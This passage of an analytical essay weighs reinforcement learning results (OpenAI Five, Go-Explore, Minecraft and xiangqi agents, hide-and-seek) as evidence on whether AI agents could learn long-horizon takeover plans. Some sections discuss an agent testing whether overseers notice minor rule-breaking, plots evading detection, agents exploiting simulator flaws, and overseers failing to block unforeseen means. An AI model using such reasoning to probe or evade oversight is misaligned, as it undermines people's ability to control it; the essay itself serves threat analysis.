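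Some computer scientists use this calculation to argue that RL will struggle to produce agents that carry out long plans in the open world. The useful signal shrinks exponentially with the length of the plan, the range of possible actions is enormous, and each attempt uses resources. The calculation is correct for an agent that acts at random, cannot recover from an error, and learns nothing until it succeeds. But if an agent can reduce its error rate some other way, so that p falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 per cent to 37 per cent.

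Dota 2 avoids the problem in two ways. Dead heroes come back, so few errors lose the match on their own. And in self-play one side wins every completed match, however badly both play, so even the earliest matches give the algorithm a better side and a worse side to compare. The same is true of AlphaZero's games, except for draws. This helps explain how both systems could start from random play, and is a reason not to expect the same success in a task where every early attempt fails.

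Learned value estimates spread a rare reward back over the steps that led to it. Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five to predict its chance of winning from short segments of play. The training target was the true result if the segment contained the end of the match, and otherwise the network's own prediction at the end of the segment. This way, information about results travelled backwards through the match about half a minute at a time. In its first game against OG, which lasted 38 minutes, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 95 per cent after about 18 minutes. An agent trained with such estimates can benefit from reaching a promising position long before the match ends, but the estimates have to be learned from matches that one side won.

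### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge rarely rewards the agent. To earn the first reward, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder in the first chamber, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder to reach a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, the algorithm that had trouble with altered Atari games, scored zero after 200 million frames.

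Salimans and Chen avoided the problem by using a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that gradually become harder. They recorded one successful game and started the agent just before the end of it. Once at least 20 per cent of the agent's runs from that point matched the recording's score, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, and they repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning. At each stage the agent had only a short stretch to learn, because it had already learned to play most of what came next.

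They also tested the idea on a toy problem, a walk of N steps with two possible actions at each step, one of which sends the agent over a cliff. An agent that always starts from the beginning needs on the order of 2^N random steps to reach the reward, which is about a million for N = 20. Working backwards reduces this to the order of N², or 400.

In Montezuma's Revenge the agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 for the recorded game. It used a key that reappears after a certain time, a feature the researchers had not known about. But training took 50 billion frames, and the method needs a game that can restart from any chosen moment. Other researchers trained agents to imitate human play, which requires less control over the game but usually more and better demonstrations.

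Go-Explore needs no demonstration. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier agents failed because they forgot how to get back to promising places, or took random actions on the way and never arrived. Their algorithm does the following:

1. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar ones together, with the best sequence of actions found so far for each.
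2. It picks a situation from the archive and returns to it, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. It explores from there with random actions and adds anything new to the archive.
4. After many rounds, it uses the best sequences as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with small random disturbances.

The resulting policy averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human player. Many earlier attempts had used intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Ecoffet and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that received a reward only for putting an object on the correct one of four shelves. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful sequences of actions for all four shelves, and the policies trained from them succeeded in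 99 per cent of trials.

Restoring saved states made the search efficient but was not essential. In another version, the agent had to play its way back to a situation before exploring from it. With some hand-written information about rooms, positions and keys, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge. That is still far above the human average, so the survival calculation does not set a general limit on learning from rare rewards. But every version needed a game that restarted after each failure and a score that increased when the agent eventually succeeded by chance.

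### Language models and automatic checks

Training on human text gives a language model some chance of solving a problem before RL begins, so it does not start from random play. Developers then often use RL from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal proofs, factual questions and games as suitable subjects. The program usually scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. Training raises the average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

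This is much the same feedback that AlphaZero received, with one easily obtained result per attempt and as many attempts as the developer can pay for. RL of this kind has produced substantial progress in mathematics and programming, which supports a claim about the method that extends beyond games, at least to tasks whose results can be checked reliably.

Training is still difficult when a model rarely succeeds. A common algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that a group contributes nothing to training if every answer gets the same score. If a model gives 16 answers per question, each with a 1 per cent chance of being right, about 15 per cent of groups will contain at least one right answer. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, only about one group in 6,000 will. Pretraining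 can raise a model's chance of success from the lower figure to the higher one.

Partial credit can help here, as it did in Dota 2. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a language model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Before RL, 9.2 per cent of its answers exactly matched the correct one. The same amount of training with any one of three rewards raised the average to between 27.1 and 30.7 per cent. The reward that gave credit only for exact matches did worst in all three repetitions, even though the test measured exact matches. Partial credit may help by creating differences within a group of answers, but the experiment did not establish this, and it covered only one model and one set of training questions.

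The reliability of a check matters separately from how often it yields a reward. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, since passing them means only that none detected a failure, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) compared two rewards for a model that had to say whether a Python function was correct. The first was given for a counterexample, an input on which the function supposedly fails, only if a test confirmed it. The second, the "lottery", had the same expected value at the start of training but did not depend on confirmation. The model's counterexamples became valid more often during training with the first reward, but were valid no more often than before training with the lottery. The model therefore improved only when the reward distinguished good attempts from bad ones.

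### Judging work that no program can check

Many tasks have no automatic check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, explains that the usual substitute is a reward model, which learns from human preferences or labels to score answers. Even when a check exists, it may not measure much of an answer's quality. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) therefore adds a second reward from a network that learns to tell the model's answers from human ones. For tasks with no check, it lists other methods, including rubrics (written lists of requirements) and language models that act as judges.

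In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rubrics and a judging model to train a language model to write interactive web applications. A typical requirement was that a panel open after a click. Unusable code earned 0, code that would fail when run earned 0.1, and a working application earned between 0.2 and 1, depending on which requirements it met. The judge also traced each failure to the lines probably responsible, and in below-average answers those lines counted up to three times as much in training. The pass rate on MiniAppBench, a benchmark for such applications, rose from 26.85 to 41.25 per cent.

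This is also reward shaping, with a rubric and a judge in place of OpenAI's list of Dota events. The result weakens the claim that RL needs an exact score. But web applications are easier to judge than long-term strategies, because the judge can inspect the finished code as soon as the model has written it. To score the first year of a ten-year plan, a judge would have to know which early developments lead to success. If the judge is wrong about that, training will produce plans that look good to the judge, whether or not they would succeed.

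### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is a good guide to the situations the learner will face later, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for recognising typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Each new case strengthened his confidence in the method.

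In a wicked environment, more practice can make an agent's judgment worse. In the earlier example, two chess moves win 52 and 50 per cent of games. If faulty records made the weaker move appear to win 55 per cent, then after 5,000 games with each, it would seem better by three percentage points, or three standard errors. The agent would be almost certain of the wrong answer, and another million games recorded the same way would make it more certain.

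Frequent rewards can still mislead an agent. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns a reward each time its straight-line distance to a coffee machine shrinks. This feedback may lead the robot into a dead end.

Some steps in a takeover plan would give reliable feedback, and others would not. An agent trying to raise money can see its balance, and one trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether it has access. Such feedback can be nearly as exact as a game score. Finding out whether people have become suspicious is much harder. Suppose the agent breaks a few minor rules to see how closely anyone is watching, and nothing happens. Perhaps nobody noticed, or investigators are gathering evidence before they act. An agent that counted the silence as a success would conclude that it was safe even if it was under investigation.

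An agent is therefore unlikely to learn this part of a takeover the way AlphaZero learned chess, by trying it repeatedly and keeping what works. But trial and error is only one way to learn. Human conspirators lack the same feedback, and some have succeeded, partly by studying how earlier plots failed. A language model's training data includes many of the same histories, though they are an imperfect substitute for experience because they omit plots that nobody discovered.

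## Episode length and how far ahead an agent plans

Because a takeover plan would run for years and a Dota 2 match lasts 45 minutes, a sceptic might conclude that OpenAI Five shows nothing about plans of that length. An enthusiast might reply that its training gave substantial weight only to rewards a few minutes ahead, yet it played well over whole matches, so perhaps strategies can outgrow the rewards that produced them. Both arguments mix up different lengths of time. There are four:

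| Length | What it measures | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | Time from the start of a run to the reset | About 45 minutes |
| Reward horizon | Stretch over which future rewards still carry substantial weight | 3 minutes in the agent used as a base for experiments |
| Gradient window | How far back training traces an error through the network's memory | 16 steps, or about 2 seconds |
| Span of the strategy | How long a course of action takes to pay off | Many minutes |

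The game determines the length of an episode, and OpenAI's engineers chose the reward horizon and the gradient window. The span of a strategy is the least certain of these four lengths because observers have to infer it from how the agent plays.

### What a reward horizon measures

A reward k steps away has weight γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. The weights of all future steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying this sum by the length of a step, T, gives the reward horizon, H = T / (1 − γ). Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight shrinks exponentially. A reward t seconds away has a weight of about e^(−t/H), which is 37 per cent when t = H and 5 per cent when t = 3H.

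With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes (2,700 seconds) away has weight e^(−15), or about 3 in 10 million. With a horizon of 720 seconds the weight is e^(−3.75), or about 2 per cent. Berner and colleagues used a range of horizons, which treat distant rewards very differently:

| Horizon | Where OpenAI used it | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
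| 45 seconds | Shortest in the horizon experiment | 2 in a million | 1 in 10²⁶ |
| 3 minutes | Base agent | 3.6% | 3 in 10 million |
| 6 minutes | Rerun, late in training | 19% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 12 minutes | Longest in the horizon experiment | 43% | 2.4% |
| 14 minutes | OpenAI Five, at the end of training | 49% | 4% |
| 1 hour | Agent rewarded only for winning or losing | 85% | 47% |

Even the shorter horizons here were long for the time. OpenAI's 2018 post on the project gave half-lives. A half-life is the delay after which a reward has lost half its weight, and it is about 0.69 times the horizon. During the training run described in the post, the half-life grew from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five, was half a second.

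Still, with a three-minute horizon, the reward for winning had practically no direct effect on what an agent learned to do at the start of a match. Winning earned each hero a reward of 5, which was worth about 1.5 millionths when discounted over 45 minutes. A single unit of gold earned 0.006 immediately, about 4,000 times as much. In the opening, the agent was therefore learning to collect gold, experience and towers.

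### Long-range play from a short horizon

We need to explain how an agent can learn from rewards minutes away when it trains on a few seconds of play at a time and, separately, how it can play for a win far beyond the reward horizon.

The answer to the first is the value estimate. OpenAI Five's training scored an action on the rewards that followed over roughly the next 20 steps, less than three seconds, plus the network's own estimate of the discounted rewards still to come. The network learned this estimate from a simple relation:

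value now = reward in this step + γ × value of the next situation

Through this relation, the value of having nearly destroyed an enemy tower spreads back to the situations that led to it, much as OpenAI Five's predictions of winning spread back through a match. Moving the heroes towards the tower then raises the estimated value immediately, so the algorithm can reinforce that decision before the tower falls.

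The gradient window limits what the network learns to remember. Its memory lasts the whole match, but training adjusts what it stores according to how useful that information is within about two seconds. OpenAI Five could manage with this limit because its observations included some information it would otherwise have had to remember. When an enemy hero went out of sight, the program kept supplying the last observation of that hero and the time since then. An agent that had to recall a promise made an hour ago would not have the promise supplied to it in this way.

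Value estimates don't solve the second problem, because they discount a distant win just as heavily. Intermediate rewards stand in for the win instead. Suppose a hero can collect gold now or join an attack that will destroy an outermost tower in two minutes. Destroying the tower earns each hero a reward of 2.25. Discounting with a three-minute horizon reduces this to about 1.16, and OpenAI's adjustment for game time, which shrinks later rewards, reduces it further to 1.04. The hero should therefore give up as much as 170 units of gold for the tower.

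OpenAI saw its agent make such trades, giving up gold for control of the map, and took them as a sign that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon". But the calculation shows that a horizon of a few minutes is enough to make such a trade worthwhile. A whole match can be a series of these trades, each paying off within minutes, and the series may look to a spectator like a single 45-minute plan.

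This works only because destroying towers and earning gold bring a team closer to winning. OpenAI's staff knew that when they chose the rewards, so part of the agent's long-range knowledge came from them.

RL does not always need stand-ins for the final result. But the agent that OpenAI rewarded only for winning or losing had a reward horizon of an hour, and AlphaZero's training compared the value estimate at every move, including the first, with the undiscounted final result. Long-range play in these games therefore came from good stand-ins or from a reward horizon long enough to reach the result. None of the three agents shows strategy that extends beyond both, though people sometimes read that into the claim that agents rewarded over short periods have shown long-range strategy.

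It is also hard to say how far ahead OpenAI Five planned. Berner and colleagues asked whether an agent near a tower plans to destroy it or is just doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. To find out, they trained small networks to read the agent's memory and predict which buildings each hero would soon help to destroy. In the first game against OG, the predictions for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower, then fell back to zero when the human players chased the heroes away.

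So the agent's memory contained information about what it would do over the next minute or so. But some of that information may have described only the current situation, not a plan, since a hero standing beside a weak tower is likely to attack it. The predictions also gave little weight to anything much more than two minutes away, so they could not have revealed a plan for the whole match.

One habit does suggest a short horizon. The agent was quicker than people to use abilities that take a long time to recharge, which people tend to save in case a better opportunity comes up. But people may be too cautious, and the agent may have been right to use them early.

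### The horizon experiment

Berner and colleagues tested whether extending the agent's three-minute horizon would improve its play. They took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, continued its training separately with horizons of 45, 90, 180, 360 and 720 seconds, and measured how often each version beat the original. They did this instead of training each version from scratch because they expected to find long-range planning only in an agent that already played well.

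Longer horizons, up to 720 seconds (about 5,400 steps), led to more wins, with diminishing returns at the top of the range. Berner and colleagues conclude that their algorithm could assign credit accurately over long periods and learn to maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead.

A longer horizon also makes the score for an action noisier, because the score then includes more later events, many of which the action did nothing to cause. OpenAI began training with a horizon of one minute and lengthened it as the agent improved.

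The last of these increases, from six minutes to fourteen, may have made little difference. Berner and colleagues count it among the changes that turned out not to be important. Rerun, the agent trained from scratch, never had a horizon longer than six minutes, yet it easily beat the final OpenAI Five. Rerun had other advantages, so a longer horizon might still have helped it. But its success shows that an agent can reach the highest level of play while giving almost no weight to a win 45 minutes away, provided that the stand-ins are good.

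Every planning horizon in the experiment fits inside one match. The game resets the gold, heroes and buildings when a match ends, so training could not favour a sacrifice in one match that brought an advantage in another. By contrast, someone who spends a year building a reputation needs it to last through many separate successes and failures. The experiment provides no evidence about whether the same algorithm could learn to work towards such a long-term goal.

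### From twelve minutes to a year

A year is about 44,000 times as long as the 720-second horizon. If an agent kept the same step length and discount factor γ, a reward a year away would have a weight of e^(−43,800), which is a decimal point followed by about 19,000 zeros. A one-year horizon with 0.133-second steps would require a γ of about 0.999999996.

These figures depend on the length of a step. An agent that makes one decision a day has a one-year horizon when γ = 1 − 1/365, or about 0.997, which is lower than the value OpenAI's base agent used. Its year is 365 steps long, compared with 5,400 steps for twelve minutes of Dota. If an agent can act in larger units, a plan that takes a long time may contain few decisions, as when a company director decides to open a factory but doesn't direct each bricklayer.

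Abstraction of this kind moves some of the difficulty into carrying out each large step. "Hire a good engineer" is one item in a director's plan, but it can take whoever does the hiring weeks of work. The survival calculation for rare rewards also applies here. If each large step has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal error, a plan of 365 steps succeeds about 2.6 per cent of the time. Real plans often succeed despite much higher rates of failure because people can usually try again, as the director can when a candidate turns down the job.

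Subgoals are another way to shorten a plan. The planner can judge each decision by whether it helps reach the next subgoal, as OpenAI Five did with towers, instead of by a result a year away. A builder also has good subgoals, since the foundations must be laid before the walls go up and an inspector can check each stage.

Other plans have worse measures of progress. A group plotting to take power might count each new supporter as progress, but each one could also give the plot away, so the chance of success might fall as the number of supporters rose. There may be no equivalent of OpenAI's reward list for such a plan, or there may be one but nobody knows what belongs on it.

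The factor of 44,000 therefore shows only that one cannot simply stretch OpenAI Five's training to cover a year. It does not rule out year-long planning by an agent that works with larger steps and sensible subgoals, though such a plan may not be worth making in an unpredictable world.

Agents built on language models can work in larger steps. A person can give them a distant goal in words, and one of their programs or instructions may cover a minute of action. Two experiments published in October 2026 tested how well such agents carry a plan through, in one game where nearly every mistake hurts the agent's chances and another where most mistakes do little harm.

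### Finding the right move without winning

In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) tested language models on xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Their benchmark, XiangqiBench, has 119 endgame positions in which Red moves first and can force checkmate. The model plays Red against Pikafish, a strong xiangqi program, and gets credit only if it wins the game.

Twelve models played each position three times in each of two conditions, for a total of 8,568 games. In the main condition, the model received the board and a list of legal moves at every turn. It could also try out a line of play on a copy of the board, but it had to choose the moves for both sides.

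Chai and colleagues stored a good first move for each position in advance, usually Pikafish's top-ranked move. In the main condition, the models opened with this move in 26.1 per cent of their games, compared with 3.3 per cent for random legal moves, but won only 13.9 per cent of the games they began this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the twelve models, played the stored move in 45.1 per cent of its games and won 22.1 per cent of them overall. Scoring only the first move would therefore have about doubled its measured success rate.

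Success fell quickly as the checkmate got further away:

| Moves to checkmate, counting both sides | Moves Red has to make | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 11.1% |
| 7 | 4 | 6.1% |
| 9 | 5 | 2.9% |
| 11 | 6 | 1.8% |

Each extra move Red had to make cut the success rate roughly in half. One would expect this if every move carried a separate risk of error, but Chai and colleagues warn against taking that model too literally, because the wins were concentrated in certain positions. Even there, wins were unreliable. In 46 positions, Gemini won at least one of its three games, but it won all three in only seven of those positions.

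The models made many mistakes when looking ahead. Single moves tried on the copied board were legal 96.3 per cent of the time, but only 37.4 per cent of lines of five to eight moves were legal throughout. When a model played the first move of a legal line, Pikafish's reply differed from the predicted one about half the time. The predicted reply wasn't necessarily bad, since several defences may be equally good, but the rest of the model's plan no longer applied.

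Looking ahead was still useful. GPT-5.5's win rate on positions it had solved before fell from 39.7 to 25.4 per cent when the researchers took away the copied board. Gemini's fell from 48.3 to 33.3 per cent, although that difference could have been due to chance.

Losing track of the pieces seems to explain less of the failure, at least for these two models. Without updated boards, lists of legal moves or the chance to try out sequences of moves, they still won 38.1 and 41.7 per cent of their games on the positions they had solved before. The second condition in the main test produced a much larger drop, but its instructions also wrongly described the board as being in the standard opening position, and models often tried moves that were legal only from that position.

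XiangqiBench is good evidence that an agent can name a sound first move without being able to carry out the rest of the plan, but only weak evidence of a general limit on machine planning. The plans were short, and Pikafish, which has exact rules and searches systematically, found forced mates in nearly all of these positions, typically in less than a second. The twelve models also did not include newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

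The benchmark also had faults. Because of a software error, the models were told that no move gave check, even when one did, which may have reduced their wins. In two positions that Pikafish could not load, a simpler program did nearly all the defending, and these positions accounted for 39 of the 178 wins in the main condition.

### Twenty-seven hours in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players gather materials from a world made of blocks to build tools and shelters. A player who dies comes back to life and can often recover what they were carrying. The game has no required goal, but many players consider it finished when they kill a monster called the Ender Dragon. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave this goal to four agents built on a Google language model. The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times.

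Faldor and colleagues list thirteen dependent steps from the start of the game to the dragon. The agents had to make iron tools, build a portal to an underworld and collect two rare ingredients there. They combined these into Eyes of Ender, which point towards an underground fortress and open the portal to the dragon's home. After ten minutes, one agent used the game's chat to propose a division of labour, and the agents soon settled into roles. They opened the underworld portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes, but took more than six hours to bring back one of the two ingredients.

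An agent estimated the fortress's location by throwing two eyes from different places and calculating where their paths crossed. The estimate was 43 metres from the right room, in a search that covered more than a kilometre. Later, an agent drowned while carrying all twelve eyes the team needed. Two agents told a third exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and it collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

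Fighting the dragon took about half of the run and accounted for 69 of the deaths. Crystals on top of ten pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and the agents did not work out how to deal with them until about 21 hours in. They then spent nearly five hours destroying the crystals and killed the dragon 39 minutes after destroying the last one.

The run lasted as long as 36 Dota matches, but each agent made fewer decisions than an OpenAI Five hero makes in one match. An agent acted by writing a short program, such as one that walked to a place and mined all the iron nearby, and the median program ran for 33.5 seconds. The four agents wrote 2,783 programs, or about 700 each. Even if every call to the language model counts as a decision, each agent made about 6,000, while an OpenAI Five hero chose 20,000 actions in 45 minutes.

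The agents kept track of their plan by recording coordinates, lessons and unfinished work in files they could reread, because the software shortened their record of recent events whenever it grew too long. They also corrected one another. One agent reported, one second after burning to death, that it was returning with an ingredient, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

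Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment, learned to play Minecraft from scratch through reinforcement learning. It received rewards for intermediate steps on the way to finding a diamond, and its developers reset the game every 30 minutes so that it would learn general rules and not get used to one world. Hafner, one of the developers, told Scientific American that Dreamer needed around nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, which takes an expert 20 to 30 minutes. Gemini, by contrast, already knew Minecraft from its training data, according to *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

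The agents also had ready-made commands for walking, digging, crafting and attacking from Mineflayer, the software library they used to control the game, and a plugin planned their routes. Mineflayer gave them information that human players can't see, including a number for the dragon's current phase of behaviour. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that an agent using commands like these gets different support from one using a keyboard and mouse.

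An earlier attempt, described in Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, gives a clearer idea of how much such support can shorten a task. A single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 high-level tools killed the dragon in just under four hours and died once. It played on Normal difficulty, whereas the Gemini agents played on Easy. The runs used different models as well as different tools, so the comparison is only suggestive.

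DeepMind reported only one run of its four-agent team, so the result doesn't show how often the team would succeed. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports task lengths as the time a skilled person would need, which is a different measure from the 27 hours. People take a median of 45 hours to finish Minecraft, but the record for a randomly generated world is under seven minutes.

The result shows that language-model agents can pursue one goal through many dependent steps for more than a day. It gives little support to the claim that self-play or short-range rewards would produce the same ability, because the model already knew about the game and the agents learned during the run by writing notes. Minecraft also has unusually good subgoals, since every world requires the same ingredients and portals to reach the dragon. The agents could die hundreds of times along the way because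 they usually lost only some items and had to walk back. If one death had ended the attempt, as one exposed step might end a takeover, they would have failed long before reaching the dragon.

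## Fixed sets of actions and means nobody listed

The four Minecraft agents worked from a ready-made list of commands. Part of strategy is noticing what can be done, and whoever writes such a list does this for the agent, which only has to choose from it. These possibilities are called affordances, meaning things an object or situation lets an agent do, whether or not anyone has listed them. A chair affords sitting, but also reaching a high shelf or wedging a door shut, and nobody could list every use. A sceptic can therefore object that game-playing agents have shown skill at choosing among listed means but not at finding new ones, which a takeover plan would probably require.

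### What OpenAI's engineers put on the list

At each step, OpenAI Five chose a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. Depending on the action, it also chose one of 189 units to aim at, one of 81 points on a small grid, and one of the next four frames to act in. Berner and colleagues counted the actions available in its two games against OG and found an average of 8,000 to 80,000 per step, depending on the hero. Chess offers about 35 legal moves per turn and Go about 250.

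The agent could do fewer different things than these figures suggest. On average, it had only 8.1 primary actions to choose from, and the rest of the count came from targets, positions and timing. Simple filters had already removed actions that were useless at that moment, such as casting a spell that was still recharging.

Hand-written scripts decided for the agent which spells to improve, which items to buy, which items to keep ready, and where to send the courier that delivers them. The engineers also left out items that let a player control several units at once. Berner and colleagues believed the agent could have played better without the scripts, but saw no reason to remove them once it had reached a superhuman level. Although the agent had this help, its use of scripts is not evidence that it could not have learned to make these decisions itself.

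Limiting the game to 17 heroes made choosing a team much easier. With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 possible match-ups between two teams of five, few enough for OpenAI to compute the agent's estimated chance of winning each one in advance. A program then picked heroes by working through the opponent's possible replies. With all 117 heroes, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ match-ups, 4.6 billion times as many.

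People play Dota 2 with a keyboard and mouse, which are harder for a beginner to use than a fixed list of commands. If a useful command takes four key presses or clicks, each with 100 possibilities, an agent acting at random would produce it about once in 100 million tries. The agent would pick the same command about once in eight tries if the designers put it on a list of eight. Karpathy's early web agent failed because it so rarely produced useful commands by chance. But a keyboard can also open other programs, so an agent that uses one can do things that aren't on the list.

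A short list of commands still allows an enormous number of strategies. With 8,000 choices at each of 20,000 steps, the number of possible sequences has about 78,000 digits. OpenAI Five combined moves and attacks to find a strategy that was not on any list, trading one side of the map for the other. A company director can do much of the job with a keyboard of about 100 keys. Dota 2 is closed because the program turns everything the agent does into an event in the game, and a longer list of commands would not change that.

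### Small worlds and missing options

In Bayesian decision theory, an agent gives each possibility a probability and each outcome a value, then picks the option with the highest expected value. Leonard Savage, who laid down the theory's principles, held that it was valid only in a "small world". *Making decisions in large worlds* discusses the two proverbs he used to explain this: people can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large one they have to cross some bridges when they come to them.

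Dota 2 has too many possibilities for anyone to examine them all in advance, so in one sense it is a large world too. But its program already contains every situation the player could face. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when a decision-maker's limited picture of the world is adequate for a given decision. A game's list of commands is adequate because nothing missing from it can affect the score. Someone planning a political campaign cannot check whether their own list of options is adequate, because they would need to know what was missing from it.

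Economists and philosophers call this unawareness. Evidence can correct a misjudged probability because the possibility is already in the person's model, but someone unaware of a possibility has no probability to correct. Working out hidden rules, as players do in ARC-AGI-3, is easier in this respect because the player can already make every move and only has to learn what the moves do.

Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* counts a person as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. By this definition, people can be unaware of a possibility because they lack the concept or because they are absent-minded. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, importing coal seemed a viable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson think it safe to assume that the decision-makers were unaware of some of today's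 options, such as large-scale wind and solar power.

Another of their examples shows why studying a fixed list of options more closely cannot add a missing one. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She believes her only options are to release a moth that may eat it or to keep uprooting the plants by hand. Suppose eradicating the cactus is worth 100 to her, failing is worth 0, and a wasted release subtracts 10. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the moth will eat the cactus.

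| Option | Moth eats the cactus (50%) | Moth does not (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | 100 | −10 | 45 |
| Uproot by hand | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she knew for certain what the moth would do, she would release it only when it was going to work, and her expected value would rise to 50. No amount of research into these two options can raise it higher. Now suppose that a chemical spray she has never thought of has an 80 per cent chance of eradicating the cactus, with the same loss of 10 if it fails. Its expected value is 78, so just thinking of the spray would help her more than perfect knowledge of the moth. Her table also omits the possibility that the moth will attack native plants, and applying more computing power to the same table would not reveal this.

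### When exploring finds what is missing

A decision-maker who suspects that something is missing can look for it. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study when this works. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment in RL. They add an "explore" action to it, which may reveal an option the decision-maker did not know about. Suppose one option is missing, and let D(t) be the probability that the t-th attempt finds it if all earlier attempts have failed. The probability that the first t attempts all fail is

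(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(t))

If D(t) is always 1 per cent, this product shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows. Suppose instead that the obvious ideas come first and later attempts are much less promising, so that D(t) = 1/(t + 1)². The product after t attempts is then (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which stays above one half. The first ten attempts have a 45 per cent chance of finding the option, and all later attempts, however many, add less than five percentage points.

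Halpern and colleagues prove a general version of this. As long as no single attempt is certain to succeed, an algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour if and only if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite. When the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee this even if the decision-maker knows that exactly one option is missing and how much it is worth. A mathematician, for example, may know the value of a proof that nobody has found.

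If an agent can sample at random from a finite, well-understood set of actions, its chance of finding the missing one is the same on every try, so it will find that action with enough practice. Halpern and colleagues give the controls of a helicopter as an example, and Dota 2's commands are another. In the open world, nobody knows how D(t), the chance of finding new means of gaining power, changes over time, so the theorem does not establish a limit there. To show that there is one, a sceptic would have to prove that D(t) falls quickly enough for its sum to be finite.

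People also prepare for options they cannot yet describe. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) models decision-makers who expect to discover things they cannot now imagine and who place a value on those discoveries. A company does this when it keeps some cash for unforeseen opportunities. An agent trained in a game whose command list never grows has no reason to learn such a habit. OpenAI Five's engineers did keep adding actions, but sometimes the agent quickly learned never to use a new one, and so missed the few situations in which that action would have helped.

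### Hide-and-seek

Agents in closed games have nevertheless found means that their designers did not foresee. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects, and lock them in place so that the other team could not move them. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40 per cent of each 240-step episode. After that, the hiders earned a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite, but neither team was directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps.

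The agents trained by self-play with PPO, like OpenAI Five, and went through six strategies:

| Strategy | Team | Approximate episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a shelter from boxes and locking them | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into the shelter with a ramp | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the play area | Hiders | 110 million |
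| "Surfing" on a box to the shelter | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | After surfing |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage. But the seekers learned to bring a loose box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. This works because an agent's movement command applies a force to its body even when its feet are off the ground. If the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The designers had written the movement rule but had not realised that, combined with the grab command, it would let agents ride boxes. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

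The agents also exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders ran out of the playing area, shielding themselves with boxes. The final design included a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. The designers had fixed every rule in advance, as in any closed game, but did not know everything the rules allowed.

The hiders locked the ramps, which seemed to be the seekers' only tool, but left them at the edge of the play area, where the seekers could use them. Overseers of a capable agent have the same problem if they try to prevent misuse by listing the means it might use and blocking each one.

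### A racing boat and a platform game

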